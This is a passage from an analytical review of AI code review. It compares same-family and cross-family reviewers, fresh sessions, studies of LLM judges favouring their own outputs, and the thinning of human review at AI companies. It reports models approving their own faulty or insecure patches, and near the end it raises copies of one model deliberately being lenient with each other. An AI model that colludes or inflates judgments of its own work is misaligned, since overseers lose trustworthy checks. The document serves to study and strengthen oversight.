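The gain of 14 points is statistically significant, but the two reviewers in the mixed pair were still far from independent. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. With independent errors, both would have found about 24 of the same ones:

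56 × 64 / 150 ≈ 24

The pair would then have found 56 + 64 − 24 = 96 errors. But both reviews caught 35 of the errors, so the pair found 85. Some errors were probably hard for any model to spot, which is enough to produce a shortfall like this.

GPT-5.4 added 29 errors to Claude's 56, while a second review by Claude added only 8. One reason is that GPT-5.4's review matched more errors overall: 64, compared with at most 37 for either of Claude's other two runs. A larger share of its findings were also new, about 45% compared with roughly a quarter for the second Claude review. Both differences could arise because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer, since a stronger reviewer finds more of the harder errors that the first review missed.

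Song therefore also ran GPT-5.4 twice. On the 29 texts for which every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% range from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be chance. The joint-miss formulas imply that a mixed pair should do at least as well as the average of the two same-model pairs, so we would expect it to beat the weaker one. The data don't show whether the gain came from using two families or from using GPT-5.4.

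Claude's results also varied widely between runs, with 56, 37 and 29 errors matched. Across the possible combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline figures come from the top of each range, but even the lowest result for a mixed pair was higher than the highest for a pair of Claude reviews.

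Other experiments have found similar variation. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) twice ran a first round of review with identical prompts on eight cases, with three attempts per case. The reviewers found the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts in one run and 20 of 24 in the other. The difference of five was larger than the gain from a second round, which added three finds in one run and two in the other. If a study runs each arrangement only once, such variation can easily look like an effect of the reviewer's family.

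### Code gave a different result from documents

Only a third of Song's material was code, and on code the outside model had no clear advantage. Claude, in a fresh session, had an F1 score of 40.7%, and GPT-5.4 had 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% to Claude's 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% to 46.9%). When GPT-5.4 saw the code without the original request, as Claude did, its F1 score was 29.8%.

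GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% on the tutorials and Claude scored 24.5%, so much of the mixed pair's advantage may come from documents. Song gives the pair results only for all 30 texts together. With ten code samples and no margins of error, it is uncertain which model does better on code.

The study has more serious weaknesses than its size. Song is its only author, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output from the model, so nobody can verify the 42.7% baseline. Song excluded one run of same-conversation review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The matching program may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it compared keywords with a Korean answer key and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

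The planted errors make this test poorly suited to the question. Claude inserted them deliberately, in separate sessions, so they are errors it could recognise. The main argument for cross-family review is that a model may overlook the errors it makes without noticing, and this test includes none of those. Greptile's design has the advantage of using real pull requests, which do contain them.

Song also repeated the comparison on older public data, in which two models had looked for errors in their own answers and Claude 3 Opus had checked the same answers. The mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two same-model reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

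### Panels of three or more models

In Song's experiment, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, reports much larger gains from one software team's reviews. Each of 18 pieces of work was reviewed by two to four models, drawn from eight versions by five companies. A person then reconciled their findings into a list of 154 confirmed issues. Seven of the eight versions found between 47% and 64% of the issues in the work they reviewed, and Gemini 3.1 found 15%. Of the 154 issues, 87 were each found by only one model. Stone estimates that one company's models cover 33.6% of the issues on average, two companies' models cover 57.1% and three companies' models cover 74.6%.

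Those averages overstate the value of adding a second company, because an issue counts as missed even if a company's models never reviewed that piece of work. Part of the gain comes from the second company's models reviewing work that the first company's models had not. Alibaba's Qwen found 45 of the 88 issues in the work it reviewed, or 51%, but the estimate counts this as 45 of 154, or 29%. Across all five companies, average recall on work the models had reviewed was about 51%, compared with 33.6% at the start of the curve.

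Another difficulty is that the list of issues consists almost entirely of what the models found. It leaves out defects that all of them missed, which makes the reviewers seem to complement each other more than they do. Suppose a project has 120 defects and two reviewers each find 60 independently. They will share about 30 and find about 90 in total. Each has found two thirds of those 90, so if the list were complete, independence would predict an overlap of 40. The actual overlap of 30 makes it look as if each reviewer tends to find what the other misses, although their errors are independent. Stone takes the low overlap between companies as consistent with uncorrelated errors, but a list built this way can't test that.

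As Stone points out, no model reviewed the same work twice, so the study can't compare adding a review by another company's model with running the same model again. Stone also avoids ranking the models closely, partly because one of the reviewers, a Claude model, helped write the answer keys. The study gives good reason to doubt that one AI review is complete, but much weaker evidence that the second review should come from another family.

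### What a fresh session adds

Song's experiment is the only one of the five to compare all three arrangements directly. These are the F1 scores for single reviews over all 30 texts:

| Reviewer and session | Saw the original request | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | Yes | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | Yes | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 28.6% |
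| GPT-5.4, fresh session | Yes | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, fresh session | No | 32.1% |

A fresh session alone made little difference. Compared with a review in the original conversation, it scored 1.5 points higher when Claude saw only the text and 3.3 points lower when Claude also saw the request. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but not significantly higher than the best Claude condition. Only the second pass, in which Song asked Claude to review the text again in the same conversation, scored significantly lower than that Claude condition. Asking a model to check again may mostly produce more false alarms.

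The session also seemed to have little effect on which errors Claude found. Two of its fresh-session reviews shared an average of 52% of their combined findings, and a fresh-session review shared 60% with one from the original conversation. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. These percentages are only a rough guide because they depend partly on how many errors each review finds.

Song's experiment is also a weak test of fresh sessions because the errors were planted. A model may keep defending a mistake it has just reasoned its way into, but the original conversation in this experiment didn't contain the mistakes. Konstantinou and colleagues used faults the model had made itself and found that a new conversation helped considerably, although they measured tests instead of reviews.

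In the contest study, GPT-5.5 received its own drafts as new material, with no memory of writing them, and fixed 21 of the 33 faulty ones. This improvement required neither another model family nor a stronger reviewer. But Xiang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 reviewing its drafts in the original conversation, so the benefit may come from a second attempt of any kind rather than from the fresh look.

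Stone's team had Claude Opus review code that Opus had written, in separate sessions. Those reviews missed some defects that other companies' models caught, but they caught six that no other reviewer found. If the team had only allowed reviewers from a different model family, it would have missed those six unless a replacement reviewer had found them.

### Siblings within one family

A team that uses only one company's models could have Opus review Sonnet's code, which gives it a reviewer of different strength from the same family. None of the five studies properly tests this kind of pairing. Xiang and colleagues used one model from each company. Song used two Gemini models, but only to review Claude's work. Stone had three versions of Opus, but the team used them one after another, so each reviewed different work. Greptile sorted pull requests by the product that wrote them, so its results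 don't separate Opus 4.7's reviews of its own code from its reviews of any code by other Claude models.

The best evidence on how models judge others from the same family comes from outside code review. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems in maths, logic and general knowledge and judge whether solutions were correct. They measured how much a judge helps by subtracting the share of all answers that are correct from the share of accepted answers that are correct. They call this difference the gain. If a model answers 60% of the problems correctly, and 75% of the answers its judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points.

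The stronger models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained most from judging other families' solutions, less from judging those of other models in their own family and almost nothing from judging their own. More capable models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This may be partly because the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. Xiang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Claude, which spent more than twice as long on each draft as GPT-5.5 and gained nothing from reviewing it again.

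In these results, judges from another family helped most on average, followed by siblings and then the solver itself. But the three averages cover solutions by different models, and a judge has more room to help when the solver is often wrong. The study also counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although they come from the same company, so some of its cross-family pairs are what most teams would call siblings. The gain fell as two models' answers became more similar, so two models from one company could still make a useful pair if their answers differ enough.

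## Do models judge their own code more leniently?

A model may approve its own faulty code because the reviewing session has the same misunderstanding as the session that wrote the code. In that case, it would approve the code no matter who had written it. The model may instead be lenient, letting a fault pass in its own code that it would report in someone else's.

A model is lenient toward its own code if it objects when a stranger's `fee_rule` accepts a stay of 0 hours, but not when its own does. A model that mistakenly treats part-hours at the car park as free will approve any function that charges 4 for a 90-minute stay, whoever wrote it, so that error comes from ignorance rather than leniency.

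Leniency is easy to remove because the model can already recognize the errors in its code. Hiding who wrote the code, for instance by starting a new session, may be enough. If the model lacks the knowledge to recognize an error, new sessions won't help, and the team needs a check that draws on different information, such as a review by a person or another model, or a test whose expected answers come from another source.

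### Preference for a model's own answers

Research on this question largely starts with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The paper used summaries to study self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above other texts that people consider equally good. All three models evaluated could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained a model to recognise its own work better, its self-preference grew in proportion, which suggests that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it.

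When a model prefers its own summary, it is hard to tell bias from good judgment because a summary has no single correct answer. Bias is easier to measure with code because tests can check whether it works. A model that writes better code deserves more approvals, so Crupi and colleagues don't just compare approval rates. They compare the number of functions a judge accepts with the number that pass their tests. This measure can show no bias even when every judgment is wrong, as would happen if five of ten functions were correct and the judge accepted only the other five.

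Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models choose between their own answer and another model's, on tasks that included short Python exercises. When only one answer was correct and the largest models preferred their own, they were usually right. But when a large model's own program was the wrong one, the model still chose it roughly 50–75% of the time.

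That looks like strong leniency, but a model that failed an exercise may simply be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one. To check, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that is merely ignorant should vote for both equally often. These are results for four judges on the Python exercises, using the judges' voting probabilities instead of their final verdicts:

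| Judge | Vote for own wrong program | Vote for another model's wrong program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.8% | 31.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 |

(The middle column is calculated from the other two.)

Only the difference can count as leniency. It was statistically significant for seven of the 11 judges on the Python exercises, but never more than about 10 points. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across all their datasets to the judges' difficulty with the questions. The models used as judges are old by now. Each had only 45 to 147 wrong programs to judge, so the differences for individual judges are rough estimates.

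A newer study of general questions, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compared 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that more capable models were not necessarily less biased towards their own answers. Two other AI judges decided which answers were equally good, and their scores agreed only moderately. Scoring separate qualities one at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, by an average of 1.22 places. Neither study covered code, where tests can show whether a preference was deserved.

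### Recognising code by its style

A model that isn't told who wrote a program can recognise it as its own only by its style. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether models can do this. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short Python problems. They then showed each model one solution at a time, some its own and some by other models, and asked whether the model had written it.

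The researchers scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model correctly says it wrote a program and how often it correctly says it didn't. Guessing scores 50%, and so does giving the same answer every time. The models scored between 49% and 58%. Raw accuracy would have been misleading. Claude Haiku was right 65.7% of the time on one set of problems, but always answering no would have scored 66.7%, because two thirds of the programs weren't its own. GPT-5 never said it had written a program in 1,668 trials.

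When models were shown two programs and had to pick their own, their accuracy depended mostly on which model had written the other one. Claude Haiku identified its own program 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 31.5% against GPT-5. Most of the models tended to pick the longer, better-documented program, and Claude's programs were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's.

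The same habit explains most of the self-preference in Barkhordar and Thapa's study. When asked which of two unlabelled programs was better, Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. This 11.8-point difference was the only clear case of self-preference among the four pairings they tested.

They then normalised the code by removing comments, documentation and type hints, renaming local variables and standardising the layout. Applied to a commented version of `fee_rule`, this gives:

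```python
# Original
def fee_rule(hours: int) -> int:
    """Return the parking fee."""
    extra = hours - 1  # the first hour costs 4
    return 4 + 2 * extra

# Normalised
def fee_rule(v0):
    v1 = v0 - 1
    return 4 + 2 * v1
```

Normalising the code didn't change which programs passed their tests. On the normalised code, Claude chose its own program 47.8% of the time and Gemini chose Claude's 48.9% of the time, so the self-preference had disappeared. Claude had also favoured documented programs when comparing Gemini's code with DeepSeek's. Its self-preference therefore seems to have come from favouring documentation, which its own code had.

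This is good evidence against strong self-recognition, but the programs were small, averaging 7 to 20 lines, and GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the judges. The finding that self-preference disappeared comes from a single pairing, with 184 pairs of programs left after normalisation. Normalising also didn't make the code anonymous, since a simple classifier trained on examples could still tell GPT-5's normalised code from another model's 93–96% of the time. The models didn't use those differences when asked, but a model trained to look for them might.

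### Code in the model's own earlier turn

A conversation can also show who wrote the code. A chat model receives its conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the code the same and changed where it appeared. In one of their tests, models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale in three situations:

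- in the same reply as the patch
- in the next reply, after the user asked about the patch above
- in a new conversation, where the patch was part of the user's message.

The researchers used the project's tests to determine which patches were correct. They measured how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. The ratings therefore misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of passing and failing patches in the new conversation and about 11 in 100 in the same reply.

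The researchers call this self-attribution bias. It meets the definition of leniency above because the same model could tell passing patches from failing ones when they came from the user. The bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. In another test, the project files contained fake maintainer comments asking for insecure code, and the researchers kept only patches that included it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when judging its own earlier turn.

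Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. When an insecure patch appeared in a new conversation, adding "you wrote this" or naming another model as the author typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Ratings depended more on whether the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

An AUROC of 0.99 is suspiciously high for a code reviewer, since even newer models did little better than guessing in Cuadron and Gupta's test on finished changes. The failing SWE-bench patches were probably much easier to spot. Leniency can do the most harm when the model would otherwise have noticed the fault, so the difference between sessions could be smaller on harder patches.

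#### Why tests on other systems' code overstate the reviewer

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of patches from people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker on such patches, even when they placed the patches in the conversation as if the model had written them. The AUROC was then 0.99 in both the same-reply and next-reply formats. A developer could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 on other systems' code but get 0.89 when an agent reviews its own work in the same format.

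The developer might also choose the wrong approval threshold. Suppose other systems' failing patches rarely score above 6, so the developer approves everything rated 7 or higher. If the model rates its own failing patches two points higher, the developer will approve many of them.

The comparison of 0.99 with 0.89 has a flaw, however. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each rated GPT-5's code, so the gap could partly reflect a difference between the two judges rather than GPT-5's leniency toward its own code. The researchers' wider comparison of many judges and authors is more convincing, and it shows the largest shifts where a model rated its own patches.

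More reasoning may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. But Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with their stricter control. A larger reasoning budget also had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4's self-attribution bias.

#### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated leniency from ignorance even more directly, though in maths and logic problems instead of code. He placed an identical error in either the user's message or the model's own answer and measured how often the model still reached the correct result. The blind spot is the share of its success that it loses when the error is its own:

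blind spot = 1 − (success with own error / success with user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently knew enough to correct most of these errors.

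But these errors were planted, and many were trivial. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have missed most of the others because they didn't know they were errors, although a model can also overlook an error for other reasons. Planted errors therefore exaggerate how much leniency matters in normal work, because they include mistakes the model would seldom make.

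The share probably differs for code and for newer models. In the contest study by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own faulty programs in a fresh session.

### Accepting corrections

A model might also resist corrections to its own work after someone has found the fault. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with short texts that had to follow rules a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. They chose drafts that broke a rule and found an edit for each that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation where it had written the draft. Models from other families judged the same edit in new conversations.

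The study covered 85 drafts by four mid-tier models. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good fixes, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive value would mean that the writers resisted correction more. Of the writers' 39 rejections, 38 included a specific objection, such as that the edit spoiled a limerick's rhyme, and one expressed a preference for the original.

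The comparison is uncertain because the outside models' rejection rates varied so widely. The models that wrote the code rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the fixes, depending on their family, while the outside models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. If the outside models were strict, the comparison could hide some tendency of models to reject fixes to their own code. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. A cleaner test would give the same model the edit in a new conversation, as Khullar and colleagues did with their patches.

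### Which result applies to a reviewer in a new session

The three main experiments seem to disagree, but each changed something different:

| Study | What changed | Leniency towards own work |
|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Whether the same patch stood in the model's own earlier turn | Yes, mainly for failing patches |
| Barkhordar and Thapa | Whether comments, names and layout revealed the style of unlabelled code | Clear in one pairing, and gone after normalisation |
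| Guey and Bougault | Whether the true author or another model judged a verified fix | None detected |

The models in the correction study considered edits to their own writing in the conversation where they wrote it, the same setting in which Khullar's team found leniency. The difference in tasks may explain the different results. A model rating its own patch has to find the fault itself, while a model considering an edit is shown the fault. A model may therefore overlook a fault in its earlier turn and still accept a correction. This explanation is only a possibility, because the correction study also used text instead of code.

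A deployed reviewer that starts in a new session and receives only the change matches Khullar's third group, where the ratings were most accurate. A signature in the pull request may show that the same product wrote the code, but the small effect of explicit labels suggests that this matters little. The reviewer can still favour a familiar style, as Claude Haiku did, and would then also favour well-documented code from other models. An agent that writes code and then answers "is this correct?" in the same conversation matches the first or second group.

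It is less well established that a new session helps models find faults. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, originally reported that review in a new session beat a single review in the same conversation, but the revised paper withdraws that claim because the advantage was significant in only one run.

If a new session removes most of the leniency, the main remaining disadvantage of same-model review is that the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer. Some tools may still review code in the original conversation to save money, because a follow-up question there can reuse computation the model has already done. Khullar and colleagues identify this reuse as a reason developers might choose the less reliable arrangement.

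## What this means for the oversight of AI-written code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge.

### Who checks the code now

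Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but doesn't state who must approve a merge or whether a person reads every change. It calls human review a bottleneck. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If every engineer's output grew that much, someone who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes would need forty to read them at the same pace. Anthropic warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but more lines still take longer to review.

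Anthropic also tested its reviewer on past failures, and estimates that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The test is useful because those bugs had got past every check in place at the time. However, Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the result is only weak evidence of how well Claude finds bugs in code that Claude wrote. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. It also uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeed, so its reported success rate of 76% on the most open-ended tasks also relies on Claude judging Claude's work.

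Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report similar shares of AI-written code, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) put at 75% or more of new code at each company in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They also quote staff at two of the companies. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic at a stage they describe as automated development in which people intervene only in exceptional cases. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are individuals' accounts, not company policies, but Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes figures on how well its staff understand the code its agents write.

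At other companies, AI review mostly seems to supplement human review. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, gains customers if companies worry about agents checking themselves. An earlier 2026 LeadDev report found only 28% using AI tools for code review, so the reported share probably depends on whom a survey asks and how it words the question.

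A survey by a second vendor, TestMu AI, which sells software-testing tools, links AI checking to worse practice. In *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026), 29% of teams that use one AI model to score another regularly merge AI output they don't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. The announcement gives neither the sample size nor the method. TechRadar inferred from this difference, in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, that AI grading appears to have made the problem more likely.

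The same two percentages could arise even if AI grading had no effect. Suppose 40% of teams that use AI heavily and 10% of teams that use it lightly often merge work they don't understand, whether or not a model grades the output. If heavy users make up 63% of the teams with AI grading and 17% of the others, the rates for the two groups are 29% and 15%. Grading might still play some part, since a team that leaves checking to a model has less reason to read the code. The survey can't separate the two explanations. It also measured whether teams understood the code, and code can work even if nobody understands it.

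### How much people can still review

The best evidence on human review under pressure comes from the records of a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

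They reached that point in ten months. By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while 84% had an automated AI review, up from 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

Percentages show only part of the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The table starts from 100 pull requests and assumes that the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same period.

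| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People kept reviewing and commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while giving twice as many silent approvals.

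The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues regard this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, so reverts provide almost no information about code that works but is hard to change.

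A company can instead have people keep reviewing AI-written code and accept the delay. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton in which developers produced 30% more code with AI, but the average review took 10.48 days instead of 7.03. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in completed software.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% of survey respondents said they now more often review code less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said they do so less often. Forty percent said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described an AI-written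 fix that solved its problem but introduced a fault in the way people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one company, and about 9% of those invited took part. Most respondents (78%) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume. The researchers suggest that overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so the tools may not be the cause.

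In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. On another question, 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. That last kind of review repeats the test suite's work and adds very little protection. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture, which tests can't check.

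Human reviewers also comment less on code in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues counted their comments per thousand changed lines in the projects of 224 organisations. By mid-2026, the rate was 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with traceable AI use and 46% for those with no detected AI use, although some of the latter probably also contained AI-written code. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in 2024.

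Organisations disagree about whether to require human review. As Newman and colleagues note, the guidelines of the security foundation OWASP and the operating-system project Debian require it for every change, while the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. The figures above suggest that a blanket requirement has a practical weakness, because a reviewer with twice the load can satisfy it by clicking "approve" without properly reviewing the code.

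### Measuring what each check adds

Suppose agents submit 100 defective changes and the tests stop 60 of them. A reviewer that catches 60% of the remaining 40 lets 16 through. If it catches only 30%, it lets 28 through, nearly twice as many.

Both percentages can describe the same reviewer:

| Defective changes | Number | Reviewer catches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests stop them | 60 | 48 | 80% |
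| Tests miss them | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

On a benchmark containing all 100 changes, this reviewer would have a recall of 60%. But the tests would have stopped 48 of the 60 changes it caught. A team needs to know the reviewer's recall on the defects that earlier checks missed, which is 30% here.

The same reasoning applies to a person who reviews the code last. If reviewers catch half of the defects in the changes they read, reading every change would stop 14 of the 28 remaining defects. If they read only 21% of changes carefully, roughly the share that drew a human comment at He's company, they would stop about three, and 25 would reach users.

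A team can estimate this recall from its own history. It collects bugs that reached users, finds the change that introduced each one, and gives the reviewer that change with the project as it stood at the time. Then it counts how many of the bugs the reviewer reports. Anthropic's retrospective test followed this pattern. The bugs should be recent and the code private, because a model's training data may include fixes to older bugs in public code. If the reviewer will be checking code written by agents, the bugs should come from such code too.

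Few teams could do this today, because they'd need a record of the defects that escaped. In the LeadDev survey, 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, while 30% said they track how many AI tokens they use. In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. That protects the team from false alarms but not from defects the AI reviewer missed, because the person checks only what it flagged.

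### Review by the same model family

Reviewing code with a model from the same family as the one that wrote it is cheaper and more convenient. The team needs only one supplier, one set of permissions and one set of project instructions. If the review continues the original conversation, the model already has the relevant files and the reasons for each decision in its context, so the team pays for less repeated reading. This context can prevent needless objections to code that is unusual for a good reason, but it also brings the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. Giving a new session a written summary of the requirements and design decisions would keep much of the benefit.

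Confidentiality is harder to get around. A company that already lets one supplier process its code would need another contract to add a second, and the code could then leak from one more place. For an AI developer, the best outside reviewer may be a direct competitor's model, and the code under review may be the software that trains the developer's own next model. The developer could instead run an open model on its own machines, but if that model is much weaker, it may add less than a second run of a strong one.

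The case against having a model from the same family review AI-written code is that both models may lack the same knowledge, so no check catches the resulting mistake. The agent that assumed part-hours at the car park were free wrote both its function and its test on that assumption. A reviewer that assumes the same will find the function correct and the test sensible. The code then passes its test and is approved with the mistake still in it.

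Whether a reviewer from the same model family catches more defects than an outside one depends on how many defects come from misreadings the family shares. Suppose tests miss 40 defects, 15 of them from shared misreadings. A same-family reviewer that misses those 15 but catches 60% of the other 25 stops 15 defects. An outside reviewer that catches half of every kind stops 20, although it is worse on ordinary bugs. If only five of the 40 came from shared misreadings, the same-family reviewer would stop 21. Nobody has measured this share for real projects, so teams can't tell from general principles which reviewer would catch more.

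Copies of one model could also be deliberately lenient with each other, which is a reason to keep at least one check that doesn't depend on that model.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers every kind of fault. The table shows six remedies applied to three faults from the car-park example: the free part-hours, a deleted check for stays of 0 hours, and a 24-line fee table in which every fee is correct.

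| Remedy | Free part-hours | Deleted check | Table of correct fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from another family | If it reads the rule differently | Possibly | Possibly |
| New session of the same model | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Hidden tests from the owner's rules | If one covers a part-hour | If one covers 0 hours | No |
| Human audit of a random sample | If sampled and the auditor knows the rule | If sampled | If sampled |
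| Structural metrics | No | No | Yes |
| Formal verification | If the specification has the right rule | If the specification covers 0 hours | No |

**Cross-family review**, in which a model from another company reviews the code, is easy to set up, and developers already do it. One account in the source list of *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a tool in which Claude writes the code and Codex reviews it. Measured results range from somewhat more bugs found to a net loss of working programs, so a company should test the outside reviewer on bugs that got past its own checks before paying for it or sharing its code. The reviewer should comment on the code instead of rewriting it, since rewrites caused the losses in the contest study. It may also misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the code, especially if the request was ambiguous, and then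 only the person who wrote the request can say what it meant.

Same-model review should use a fresh session by default, because one is easy to start and removes a known source of leniency, though it doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge. The team must also control what the new session includes. If the reviewer receives the author's explanation along with the code, it may accept a wrong account of what the code does, as the reviewers of the Selenium change did.

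Hidden tests are the most direct protection against code that passes only the visible ones. Somebody other than the coding agent has to write them from the requirements, before seeing the code, or the tests may repeat the agent's assumptions. A different model could write a first draft, but a person should check the expected answers. Hidden tests also become less useful over time, because each time a team tells the agent which one failed, that test is effectively no longer hidden. Teams can reduce this problem by reporting only which requirement the code failed and by regularly adding new cases.

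**Human audits of random samples** cover only part of the code but give an unbiased estimate of the flaws that get through. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version for AI companies that tests people's understanding. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company could not release anything that depends on the work until they had filled the gaps in their understanding.

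The number of audits follows from the same formula as random testing. If a share f of the work would fail, n audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate f is 25%, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If f is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Both figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise any failure they examine.

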